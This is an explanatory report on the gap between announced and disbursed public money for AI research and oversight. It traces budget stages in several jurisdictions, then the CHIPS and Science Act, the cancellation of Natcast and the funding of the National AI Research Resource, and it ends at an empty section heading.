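# Announced and Disbursed Public Money for AI Research and Oversight

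## The stages between an announcement and a payment

Governments in the United States, Britain, the European Union and India have announced large public programs for artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years. The programs pay for research grants and for supercomputers that university researchers share, and since 2023 some have also paid for institutes that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sums range from a few million dollars a year to 200 billion euros for one European plan. Forecasters and policy analysts often use these sums to judge a state's oversight capacity, meaning its ability to test, understand and act on advanced AI systems. That capacity also depends on staff, computing power, access to the systems and legal powers, but staff and computers cost money, so it matters how much of the announced money was actually paid.

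An announced figure is the sum named in a speech, press release, strategy or cabinet decision. Before a laboratory receives any of the money, a legislature has to approve it, in some countries a budget office has to release it, and an agency has to sign a grant or contract. Each step has its own date and published figures, and much of the confusion over whether "the money arrived" comes from comparing figures from different steps.

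### The American sequence

The United States divides the process into more stages than most countries do and publishes more of it. An authorization is a US law that creates a program and sets a ceiling on its funding, usually without supplying any money. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress does not have to fund a program it has authorized, at least for discretionary spending, which it votes on each year. An authorization is easy to mistake for funding because the act lists dollar amounts for each year and the president signs it publicly. The authorized amount can be far higher than the president's request. *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that $17.8 billion was authorized for that research funder in fiscal 2026, while the president requested $3.9 billion.

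The money comes from an appropriation, a vote that lets an agency commit public money up to a stated amount within a stated period, often one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). Congress usually votes late. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the President's budget, lists only three fiscal years since 1977 for which Congress passed every regular appropriations bill on time: 1989, 1995 and 1997. In the other years, agencies have mostly started on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally funds them at the previous year's level. This creates difficulty for a new program because it has no previous year's funding.

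Next the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, releases the appropriated money to the agency by period or purpose. This step, called apportionment, was originally meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ended, but it can also slow them down. In a letter of February 21, *OMB Approved Apportionment* (2026), the office gave Commerce Department accounts another fifteen days' worth of money, even though the act providing it covered the whole year. The office can also require an agency to take a specified action before using a sum.

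Once the money is released, the agency can incur an obligation, which is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed grant or contract. The disbursement, which US budget documents call an outlay, is the cash payment that settles the obligation. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the gap between the two is one to three weeks for salaries and can be several years for major purchases and construction. Congress votes on the authority to incur obligations but has little direct control over when the cash is paid.

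Appropriated money is also available only for a limited period. *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2024) explains that when this period ends, the agency can make no new commitments with what remains, but has five more years to pay bills on commitments it made in time. If Congress set a longer period, the uncommitted part becomes carryover, which the agency may still use the next year.

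### Britain, India and the European Union

In Britain the first firm figure comes from a Spending Review, which limits each department's spending for several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. Parliament then votes the money a year at a time. Before the financial year opens on April 1, the government asks for part of the money, around 45% of departmental budgets according to the Hansard Society's *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review*. It requests the rest in the Main Estimates. HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* (2026) reached the House of Commons on April 29, four weeks into the financial year. The government revises the amounts in Supplementary Estimates, usually in February, about seven weeks before the year ends.

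In Britain, the final spending figure is called outturn. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026) defines it as expenditure that departments have actually incurred. Departments record it on an accruals basis, counting a cost when it arises even if they pay it later, so outturn is close to disbursement but not identical.

In India, an "outlay" is the total that the cabinet approves for a program, often over five years, whereas an American outlay is a payment. Each year's Indian budget gives a budget estimate for the coming year, a revised estimate for the current year (the government's mid-year update of what the program will spend) and an actual figure for the year before that. A program whose revised estimate is far below its budget estimate for the same year is spending more slowly than the government planned.

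The European Union plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, and each annual budget shows two amounts for a program. Commitment appropriations cap the legal commitments that EU institutions may enter into during the year. Payment appropriations cap the cash they may pay out that year, including for commitments from earlier years. A young program can have 100 million in commitment appropriations and 10 million in payment appropriations without the gap indicating a problem.

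### One announcement, followed to the cash

Suppose a government announces 1,000 million for AI research and safety over five years. Companies have pledged 400 million of it, and 150 million was already in the research agency's budget. The remaining 450 million is new public money, with 50 million planned for year one and 100 million for each of the four years after. In year one, the legislature votes the planned 50 million and the agency signs grants for all of it. The grants pay out 10 million in their first year and 20 million in each of the next two.

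| Step | Millions | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, five years, all payers | 1,000 | |
| Public money | 600 | Companies pledged 400 |
| New public money | 450 | 150 was in the budget already |
| Planned for year two | 100 | 350 belongs to the other four years |
| Voted for year two | 80 | The legislature left out 20 |
| Released to the agency | 70 | The budget office held back 10 |
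| Committed in signed grants | 60 | The agency ran out of time to sign the last 10 |
| Paid in year two on those grants | 20 | 40 falls due in later years |
| All new-money cash paid in year two | 40 | 20 more goes out on year-one grants |

A critic can correctly report that 4% of the promised money was paid out in year two, and a minister can correctly answer that the agency committed 75% of the money the legislature approved.

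A conversion ratio is the money that reaches one stage divided by the money at a named earlier stage, over the same years. The critic's 4% does not meet this definition because it divides one year's cash by a five-year promise that includes other people's money. The minister's 75% does meet it (60 million committed out of 80 million voted in year two), but it leaves out the 20 million that the legislature never voted. Dividing all of year two's cash by year two's vote gives 50%, which is misleading because half of that cash came from the year before. In a program that is winding down, the same calculation could exceed 100% while the agency signs nothing new. Combining the two years reduces this distortion. The legislature voted 130 million, of which the agency committed 110 million (85%) and paid 50 million (38%).

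Governments publish ratios of this kind. The Office of Management and Budget uses an "outlay rate", the share of a given year's budget authority that is paid out in a particular year, and puts the first-year rate for 2027 at 78% across the whole federal budget. The equivalent in the invented program is 20 divided by 80, or 25%. The lower rate does not indicate failure, because Social Security and similar payments, which go out almost as soon as the law provides for them, raise the federal average. A program of multi-year grants or a new supercomputer should fall well below that average.

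The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) shows US research spending falling from $202.3 billion in 2024 to $192.2 billion in 2025, although Congress funded agencies at the same level in both years. The 2024 figure is an "actual", which can include money from earlier votes, while the 2025 figure is an "estimate", which may leave out canceled or transferred sums. The Research Service offers several such explanations but could not determine which was right. The 5% fall may therefore be largely a change of definition, and a ratio based on the two figures would have the same problem.

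### Five reasons for the gap

An announced figure can exceed the payments for five reasons, and the example contains all of them.

1. It covers several years. Dividing by the number of years is a start, though new programs tend to spend little at first, and an even split will make the early years look worse than they are.
2. It includes other payers, such as companies, universities or regional governments. Their money may well arrive, but it will not appear in the national government's accounts.
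3. It repeats old money, from an existing budget or an earlier announcement. Laboratories do receive this money. They would have received it anyway, so it adds nothing to what the state could already do.
4. It was never voted. The government named a sum, or Congress authorized one, and the legislature did not supply it.
5. It was voted and not spent, because the budget office held it back or because the agency could not hire, buy or sign in time.

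In the example, the headline figure exceeds the cash paid in year two by 960 million. Multi-year totals, private pledges and old money account for 900 million of that. Anyone with a proper breakdown could have subtracted them on the day of the announcement, but governments do not always publish one. Another 40 million is a real shortfall against the plan for year two, made up of 20 million that the legislature left out and 20 million that it voted but the agency never committed. The remaining 20 million is a difference in timing.

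### Delay and loss

An agency normally pays out a grant over several years, as the researchers hire staff and submit claims. The 40 million still owed on year two's grants is delayed in this ordinary sense rather than missing. The legislature also voted 20 million that the agency did not commit, and the status of that money is unclear without the appropriation's period of availability. If the period is two years, the agency can carry the money over and sign grants with it in year three, but if it is one year, the money has lapsed.

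US law makes a similar distinction between deferring and rescinding money that a president withholds. A deferral is a temporary delay. Fiorentino and Riccard note that the law allows one only for contingencies, for savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where a statute specifically provides for it; disagreement with the program is not a permitted reason. A rescission cancels the money permanently and requires an act of Congress. The president may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the proposal, and must then release it if Congress has not agreed. In practice, a delay can also cause the money to be lost without a vote if it lasts until the appropriation expires.

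British departments can move money between years through the Budget Exchange, in which a department gives up an expected underspend and gets the same amount back the following year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites exchanges from 2025-26 as one reason its capital budget is larger in 2026-27. Part of an apparent increase can therefore be money carried over from the year before. Departments underspend regularly enough that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, subtracts an estimate of the underspend from their plans, according to HM Treasury.

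A delay still limits an institute's work. If its computing budget arrives two years late, the institute has to test AI systems without that money for those two years.

### Where to find the figures, and how late they are

| Figure | Where it appears | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| US apportionment | Budget office's public database | Two business days after approval, by law |
| US obligations | USAspending.gov; budget execution reports (form SF-133) | During the year, with a lag of weeks or months |
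| US actuals, by account | Appendix to the President's budget | Four to seven months after the year ends |
| UK sums for Parliament's vote | Main and Supplementary Estimates | Spring, then February |
| UK outturn | Departmental accounts; Treasury statistics | From July, over three months after the year ends |
| Indian revised estimates and actuals | Union Budget documents | February; actuals ten months after the year ends |
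| EU commitments and payments | European Commission's annual accounts | The following summer |
| Spending on a single program | Parliamentary answers | Days or weeks after the question |
| What the money bought | National and EU audit reports | Often a year or more later |

Most of these sources track spending by account or department, and an AI program is often a small line in a large account. A written answer to a member of parliament, or an auditor's report, may be the only place where a government gives the program's own spending. Written answers come quickly but cover only what the member asked, so it helps to check whether a minister's figure is for money "allocated", "committed" or "spent".

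New documents can also contain old figures. HM Treasury's *2025-26 Main Supply Estimates* listed that year's provision alongside outturn (actual spending) from 2023-24, the latest year with final figures. HM Treasury also strongly advises against combining figures from different editions of its statistics, because coverage and classification change between editions.

A source can also go offline even when the law requires the government to publish it. The budget office took down its apportionment database in March 2025, arguing that the documents were sensitive and "pre-decisional". It restored the database that August after losing in court, as Roll Call's *White House restores spending database it sought to keep secret* (2025) reported. The litigation was still ongoing in May 2026, when 21 attorneys general filed a brief against the shutdown, according to the California Attorney General's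 *What's There to Hide?* (2026).

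## The CHIPS and Science Act: one part funded in advance, the other left to yearly votes

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. For computer chips, the act itself appropriated $50 billion to a Commerce Department fund, including $39 billion for factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The other $11 billion was for research and development. For general science, the act only authorized higher budgets for three agencies, which still had to ask Congress for the money every year. They were the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities; the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which supports the physical sciences, mostly at national laboratories; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and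 standards agency.

Because the same Congress passed both parts in one law, the act is a fairly good test of whether appropriating money in advance helps. Both parts involve AI. The act's list of priority technologies for research starts with AI, and NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. The chip research fund has recently started paying for AI projects.

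### Authorized and appropriated sums for science

For fiscal 2023, the first year under the act, Congress authorized $22.4 billion for the three agencies and appropriated $19.6 billion, or 88%. These totals come from the *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* by the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group. NSF accounted for $2.0 billion of the $2.7 billion shortfall, and the gap between its authorized and appropriated funding has widened every year since. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's history of NSF funding, except for the 2026 appropriation, which comes from its later review of research budgets.

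| Fiscal year | NSF authorized ($ billion) | President's request | Appropriated | Appropriated / authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 9.88 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.32 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 49% |
| Four years | 62.08 | 35.89 | 36.75 | 59% |

The gap between NSF's authorized and appropriated funding grew by $7.1 billion between 2023 and 2026, mostly because Congress had set the authorizations to climb steeply. The authorized amount rose by $5.9 billion, while the appropriation fell by $1.1 billion, or 11%. A headline about NSF receiving less than half of its authorized budget is accurate, but it can give the impression that Congress halved the agency's funding.

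Even that 11% depends on counting the roughly $1.04 billion that Congress added to the 2023 budget in a supplemental appropriation. Without the supplement, the 2023 ratio is 74% instead of 83%, and the regular budget has been roughly flat. FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported that NSF's budget fell by about 8.3% in 2024. The regular appropriation rose by 2.5% that year, but the total fell because Congress did not repeat the supplement.

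The authorization for the three agencies together rose to about $26.8 billion in 2024, and the president requested $21.7 billion. NSF alone received $6.6 billion less than authorized that year, more than twice the 2023 shortfall for all three agencies combined.

NIST's totals need more care because they include earmarks, which are funds for projects that individual members of Congress choose. In 2023 NIST received $103 million more than its authorization, but $395 million of the total was earmarks, mainly for construction. The Federation of American Scientists found that without them, NIST was 19% short of its authorization. Earmarks also obscured a cut to laboratory research in 2026. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a March presentation, shows funding for that research falling 1.6%, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Earmarks in the same account rose from nothing to $405.3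 million, so the account as a whole grew by 46%.

In the act, Congress authorized $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, and it provided $500 million in 2023. That is 5% of the five-year total, but a single year's funding is better compared with an even yearly share of $2 billion, of which it is 25%.

### Why the gap opened

The usual explanation is the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a deal to raise the federal debt limit that also capped discretionary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Matt Hourihan of the Federation of American Scientists told FedScoop that the caps had held down Biden's request for 2025, which he estimated was $8.5 billion below the amount authorized for the three agencies.

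The caps explain only part of the gap. Biden sent Congress his 2024 request in March 2023, about three months before the caps became law, and it already asked for $4.3 billion less for NSF than the act he had signed the previous summer authorized. The White House's requests account for two thirds of NSF's eventual gap in 2024 and 85% in 2025, so most of the shortfall in both years was in its own budget before Congress voted. By 2025, though, the White House was working under the caps too.

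Congress never passed regular appropriations for fiscal 2025. It kept NSF at the 2024 level through a full-year continuing resolution, while the authorization rose by another $1.1 billion. In March 2025 President Trump canceled $234 million of NSF's money for building research facilities. Congress had designated it as emergency spending, but he decided that the need was not an emergency. This lowers the 2025 ratio from 54% to 53%.

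The caps did not cover 2026, but President Trump's request for that year would have cut NSF's budget by 57%. The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion and the House committee $7.0 billion. Both seem to have worked from the previous year's $9.06 billion rather than the authorized $17.8 billion. Congress ultimately approved more than twice what Trump had requested, but $310 million less than the year before.

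NSF's total budget is also a weak guide to its spending on AI. The 2026 request would have cut the agency's budget by more than half but raised AI research by 3.1%, to $655 million. If Congress had agreed, AI's share of NSF's budget would have risen from about 7% to about 17%.

### The reply that authorizations are ceilings

A defender of Congress could argue that there is no shortfall, because an authorization sets a maximum and doesn't promise any funding. On this view, appropriations as a share of authorizations mean no more than a person's spending as a share of their credit card limit.

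This is legally correct, and the history supports it. Congress passed three earlier acts, in 2002, 2007 and 2010, that authorized rising budgets for NSF, but it appropriated less than each one authorized. The ratios below use the Congressional Research Service's yearly figures.

| Years | Rise in the authorized amount over the period | Appropriated / authorized |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 78% | 74% |
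| 2008–2013 | 26% | 88% |
| 2023–2026 | 50% | 59% |

The 88% figure excludes $3.0 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus law, and including it raises the figure to 95%. Based on this history, one would have expected in 2022 that NSF would receive perhaps three quarters of its authorization, but it received less. Congress came closest to providing the full authorized amounts when they rose slowly. Three periods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because appropriators start from last year's budget, and authorizations that rise steeply soon far exceed it.

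Congress can also appropriate more than it authorized. In 2000 it gave NSF $3.91 billion, against an authorization of $3.89 billion. In 2023 CyberCorps, an NSF program that pays for cybersecurity scholarships, received $86 million, against $70 million authorized.

The reply is less convincing about how people use these numbers. The Federation of American Scientists mistakenly calls them "agency funding commitments", a common error. The authorized amounts are some evidence of what Congress thought the agencies could usefully spend, and NSF could probably have used more. In 2020 it turned down over 4,000 proposals, worth $3.9 billion, that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better. That is a real loss from the lower budget, but it would have happened without the act, and the authorization did nothing to prevent it.

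### Fiscal 2027

For 2027, the last year that the act covers, NSF's authorization rises again, to $18.9 billion. The Senate bill would give NSF $8.8 billion, or 47% of that, and NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

The president's budget would cut NIST by $993 million, partly by closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps American manufacturers, according to the Office of Management and Budget. NIST's laboratories would lose much less than that total. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), the June version of the presentation, lists laboratory programs at $729.2 million in the request and $725.4 million in the House bill, each about 14% below the 2026 level. The request would still increase CAISI's share of that money.

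NSF also entered fiscal 2027 without having awarded all the money Congress gave it for 2026, so the size of the next appropriation alone will not determine how much of it reaches researchers.

### The chip research fund and Natcast

The chip research fund did not depend on these yearly votes. Congress had appropriated the $11 billion in 2022, and Commerce only had to commit and spend it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Semiconductors* (August 2026) that four years after the appropriation, Commerce had spent $506.8 million, or 4.6% of the fund.

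The law required Commerce to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium in which companies, universities and agencies would share research facilities and build prototype chips. It also required a research program inside NIST and a program for advanced packaging, which connects several chips closely enough to work as one. Commerce could add up to three manufacturing institutes.

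Biden's Commerce Department decided that an independent nonprofit should run the center. It published the plan in April 2023 and appointed a committee to choose the board members, who then set up the nonprofit, Natcast. Commerce signed agreements with Natcast between November 2023 and January 2025. It announced the largest, worth up to $6.3 billion over ten years, after awarding $1.1 billion for a packaging facility. The two amounts add up to the $7.4 billion that both GAO and the Trump administration later cited.

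Natcast had started work by then. It signed up 200 member companies and universities and chose partners in Arizona for a prototyping facility. It also awarded $825 million to NY Creates, a nonprofit, to run a center for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest features on a chip.

On August 25, 2025, Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, ended the arrangement. His *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) argued that the agreement had been void from the beginning. An agency may not create a corporation to do its work unless a law specifically allows it, and Lutnick held that the CHIPS Act did not. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed, reversing its earlier advice to Commerce that creating Natcast was lawful. GAO records the reversal without judging which opinion was correct.

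Lutnick also objected to terms that Biden's officials seem to have written to protect the money from a new administration. They signed the main agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office. It required Commerce to pay Natcast in advance, every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones, and it left out the standard clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience. Commerce treated the agreement as though it had never existed, rather than trying to end it under its terms, so these protections did not help Natcast.

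Most of the $7.4 billion that officials and reporters have described as taken back was a commitment covering the next ten years, so that figure overstates how much cash moved. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. Natcast dismissed all its staff and closed in September 2025, and its award to NY Creates ended too.

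### The other awards

Commerce also ended or stalled most of its other outside awards. In January 2025 it had given $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit, for an institute on digital twins, which are computer models of production lines that update as the real line runs. Unlike the agreement written to be hard to cancel, this contract contained the usual termination clause. Commerce used the clause in December 2025, and officials told GAO that the award did not fit the administration's priorities. The two agreements ended within four months of each other.

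The packaging program had made three awards of $100 million each, also in January 2025. Commerce paid one recipient $11.3 million for milestones completed through April 2025. The recipient kept completing milestones without being paid until February 2026, then stopped work. Commerce had paid nothing on the other two awards, one of which it terminated in April 2026. In July 2026 it still had not decided what to do with the two awards it had not terminated.

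The cancellations total $7.8 billion, or 71% of the fund: $7.4 billion for Natcast, $285 million for the institute and $100 million for packaging.

Most of the work that continued was NIST's own. Of the $506.8 million spent, $347.3 million went to 65 research projects in NIST's laboratories, on subjects such as reference materials for chip production and methods for seeing structures below a chip's surface. By May 2026, one project was complete and the other 64 were continuing. Together, the 65 projects had produced or were preparing 91 publications and 25 standards. This part of the fund did what Congress intended, though on a much smaller scale than the rest, and never depended on an agreement with an outside organization.

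Another $79.2 million covered administration, and $64.1 million was the unrecovered Natcast money. Outside recipients whose awards had not been canceled received $16.1 million. Those items add up to GAO's total without counting the $17.3 million that Commerce paid the Semiconductor Research Corporation, whose accounts were still open. Actual spending was therefore probably closer to $524 million, which is still under 5% of the fund.

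### What Commerce has awarded since

In September 2025 the Commerce Department invited new proposals in fields including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and warned that it might ask for shares in the companies it funded. By July 2026 it had signed three awards totaling $900 million. The largest, $500 million, went to SandboxAQ to use AI to find new materials for chip manufacturing. The others went to xLight, for a lithography light source, and I-Pulse, for chips that can work in harsh conditions.

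*US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that on September 8 Commerce signed further final awards of up to $775 million with five companies for quantum computing. In November, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) announced an award of up to $100 million, and its *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) announced one of up to $38 million. These bring final awards under the new approach to at least $1.8 billion, about a sixth of the fund.

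Commerce has announced much more funding that it has not yet turned into contracts. In July it named seven companies for preliminary awards of $874 million to support the supply of computing equipment. In October it signed letters of intent for up to $389 million with four makers of chips for the energy sector, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). Counting these and all of the roughly $2 billion in preliminary quantum awards, some of which are now final, the new program totals about $4.2 billion, a little over half of what Commerce canceled.

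Even the final awards will take years to pay out. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer with the largest of the September awards, will receive its $375 million over five years as it meets milestones, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award for quantum semiconductor R&D* (2026).

GAO also could not tell from Commerce's public information how, if at all, the new awards fit the programs in the law. When Lutnick canceled Natcast's agreement, the Department of Commerce announced that NIST would take over the semiconductor center immediately. The new charter appeared about eight months later, in April 2026. In May officials said they had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning time had been lost because of the change of plan. GAO recommended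 that Commerce write a detailed plan with dates, and Commerce agreed.

### Whether money appropriated in advance is safe

The 2023 caps, the 2025 continuing resolution and the 2026 negotiations all held down NSF's budget, but none of them reduced the $11 billion chip research fund. In 2024, a NIST spokesperson told FedScoop that the chip programs had "received full appropriations", unlike other programs that Congress had authorized but not fully funded.

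The money remained available after Commerce canceled the awards. OMB's *Industrial Technology Services*, the apportionment schedule for the account that holds most of the fund, lists $8.08 billion in uncommitted chip money on October 1, 2025, five weeks after the letter to Natcast. The account received another $1.56 billion during fiscal 2026. OMB had initially held back $2.0 billion until 2027, but its revised schedule released everything, including $6.79 billion for the semiconductor center and $2.74 billion for packaging. The Congressional Research Service describes the act's appropriations to Commerce as expiring at the end of fiscal 2026, which appears to mean that the yearly installments ended then. The research account has no expiry date, and Commerce was still signing awards in November.

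As a result, NIST had more than $9 billion available for chip research in fiscal 2026, over ten times its yearly budget for laboratory programs, while Congress was cutting that laboratory budget by $13 million. NIST could not use the chip money to make up for the cut, because Congress had appropriated that money for specific purposes.

Advance appropriation removes the risk that Congress will provide less money in a yearly vote, but the administration still decides when to sign agreements and with whom. Commerce officials took until January 2025 to sign most of the large agreements, nearly two and a half years after the appropriation, and their successors canceled those agreements within sixteen months. Had Commerce signed in 2023, Natcast would at least have had time to build something, though Lutnick's legal argument would still have applied.

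The comparison with NSF is imperfect because NSF and Commerce had different tasks. NSF already had staff, reviewers and thousands of applicants, so it could start awarding a new appropriation quickly. Commerce had to create new institutions, so some of the delay in the chip fund would have occurred under any method of funding.

The factory money in the same act is a closer comparison, because Congress appropriated it the same way and it went through the same change of president. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion awarded, or 42%. Intel received $7.9 billion of the money paid out. In August 2025 Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for 9.9% of the company, and then counted the company's projects as complete. Without Intel, the share paid is 22%, still far above the research fund's.

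Commerce renegotiated its agreements with 14 of the factory recipients and kept paying them as they reached their milestones. It had also signed milestone contracts for packaging research, but it stopped paying a recipient that was meeting its milestones, so the form of the contract cannot explain the difference. Officials told GAO that they had changed the research programs to match the new administration's priorities, whereas both administrations wanted chip factories built in the United States.

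## The National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission: programs launched without full budgets of their own

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended doubling federal non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Analysts still compare federal funding with the commission's targets. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the $16 billion the commission wanted for 2025 with actual spending of roughly $3.3 billion.

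Congress never wrote the target into law, so this gap is not money that was announced but never paid. SCSP (2024), another think tank, explains that the target matches what the government spends on biomedical research. The commission also wanted a new National Technology Foundation to handle part of the money, and NSCAI's funding table gives that agency $20 billion for 2026, but Congress did not create it.

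The increase needed to reach $32 billion was also extremely steep. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in 2021 that Congress was close to meeting a more modest goal of a little over $1 billion a year across three non-defense agencies. From that level, funding would have had to double five times in five years. The NSF authorizations in the CHIPS and Science Act rose by only 50% in three years, and Congress still fell far behind them.

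### What agencies count as AI research

The official total comes from NITRD, the White House program that coordinates computing research across agencies. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives two sums, one for programs mainly about AI and one for the AI part of other programs, such as those in robotics or data management. Both sums include military programs, so the table subtracts the amounts for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and its research agency, DARPA.

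| Fiscal year | Commission's path ($ billion) | All reported AI research | Without the military | Share of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 8 | 3.91 | 3.11 | 39% |
| 2025, estimate | 16 | 4.19 | 3.34 | 21% |
| 2026, request | 32 | 2.82 | 2.19 | 7% |

The last row shows President Trump's request, and Congress rejected most of its science cuts. If AI research stayed near its 2025 level, the government reached about a tenth of the target. NITRD published these figures in May 2026, a year after the request and four months after the president signed the 2026 appropriations for NSF and the Energy Department. Even the "actual" column shows budget authority, which is permission to commit money, rather than cash paid.

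Congress mostly doesn't appropriate money specifically for "AI research". Agencies decide afterward which parts of their programs count. The AI parts of other programs made up 43% of the 2024 total, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied well over half of that. NIH counted 40.3% of its data-management research as AI in 2024, and the same share in the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request. It seems to have calculated one percentage and applied it to all three years. If so, its later figures contain no new information about how much AI research it funds.

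Two official counts of NSF's 2026 request for AI research differ on whether it would have cut or increased funding. By NITRD's count, it would have cut funding by 37%, from $825 million in 2024 to $517 million. NSF's own count starts lower, at $636 million, and shows the 3% rise mentioned earlier.

The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's AI spending in 2025 at $769 million. NITRD puts it at $646 million, but the department also counts what it pays for commercial AI tools.

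An agency can raise its AI total by relabeling grants, without giving any laboratory more money. An earlier NITRD series, described as non-defense although it includes some Defense Department offices, shows $3.1 billion for 2023, and the Atlantic Council describes funding as level at around $3.3 billion a year over four years. The estimate of about $3 billion a year therefore appears reliable, but a year-to-year change of a few hundred million could easily be the result of relabeling.

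### The National AI Research Resource

Few universities can afford the computing power their researchers need to study large AI models independently. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered a plan for a shared national facility, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The resulting plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed a single portal through which researchers and students would get computing time, data, software and training. The task force expected NAIRR to benefit fields including AI auditing, testing and safety.

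The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, was for three rounds of computing and other resources at $750 million each, one every two years, because the equipment would last about six years. A body to run the system would need another $55 to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million. The task force based its estimate partly on the cost of advanced computing, which it put at about $53 million per 1,000 users, according to HPCwire. Federal News Network reported that the task force expected the resource to start operating within 21 months if it received enough funding.

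Congress did not provide the money for a full National AI Research Resource, so NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, using computing that federal agencies already ran and resources donated by companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In July 2023, lawmakers from both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the National AI Research Resource in law. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in 2024, but neither version reached a floor vote before that Congress ended. House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025. Even if passed, the bill would have authorized the resource without guaranteeing any funding. NSF invited proposals for a permanent operating center in September 2025, although the bill had not become law.

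The first notable sum for the pilot came in the 2026 appropriations, when the Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations Bill Summary, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*. The bill that the House passed in January 2026 included the same amount, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement from an advocacy group that had lobbied for the money. The president signed the bill on January 23. It isn't clear that this gave NSF any more money overall. The Senate committee had left the agency's main research account unchanged, so in its version the $30 million was an instruction about how to divide the existing budget.

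The task force's estimate averages $433 million a year. $30 million is 7% of that, and about half the expected cost of the operating body alone. The 7% somewhat understates federal support because it leaves out the federal supercomputers that pilot users share, which agencies pay for under other budget headings. NSF reported $207 million for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications in 2025, but that money was already supporting other researchers, and the task force wanted new capacity.

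On September 1, 2026, NSF awarded the operating center to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the low end of the task force's estimate. The center will run the portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that provide computing. It will not buy computers, because NSF's terms exclude both research and infrastructure purchases, according to a summary in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

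The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and Government Executive (2026) describes the resource as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. So far, though, only its coordination has five years of planned funding, and its computing still depends on yearly budgets and donations.

### What a donated cloud credit is worth

A cloud credit lets a researcher use a company's computers up to a stated value, normally measured at list price. If a company donates credits with a list price of $20 million, an analyst who wants to know how much public money they replace has to adjust that figure downward.

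| Step | $ million | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 20.0 | |
| Price to a large customer | 12.0 | An agency buying in bulk would get 40% off |
| Used before expiry | 8.4 | Researchers use 70% of the credits |
| Spending replaced | 6.3 | A quarter of the work could have run on idle university machines |

These percentages are invented, and a real donor's could be much better or worse. The analyst needs the last line, the amount the agency would otherwise have spent to get the same work done. That amount can differ from the company's own cost, which may be little more than electricity if its processors would otherwise have been idle.

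Even the $6.3 million should be listed separately from cash. NSF can't use credits to hire staff or to buy a machine that will still be there in five years, and a researcher may have to rebuild software to run on the donor's system. The donor can decide not to renew the credits. Counting gifts as money received would also hide a shortfall in what the legislature provided.

A donation can be worth more than its price. A company might give researchers a kind of access to its models that it doesn't sell, and that no appropriation could buy. This is another reason to describe what a donation allows people to do before putting a dollar figure on it. In its announcement of the operating center, NSF mentions more than 25 private partners but puts no dollar value on their contributions, which at least avoids an inflated total.

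### The Genesis Mission

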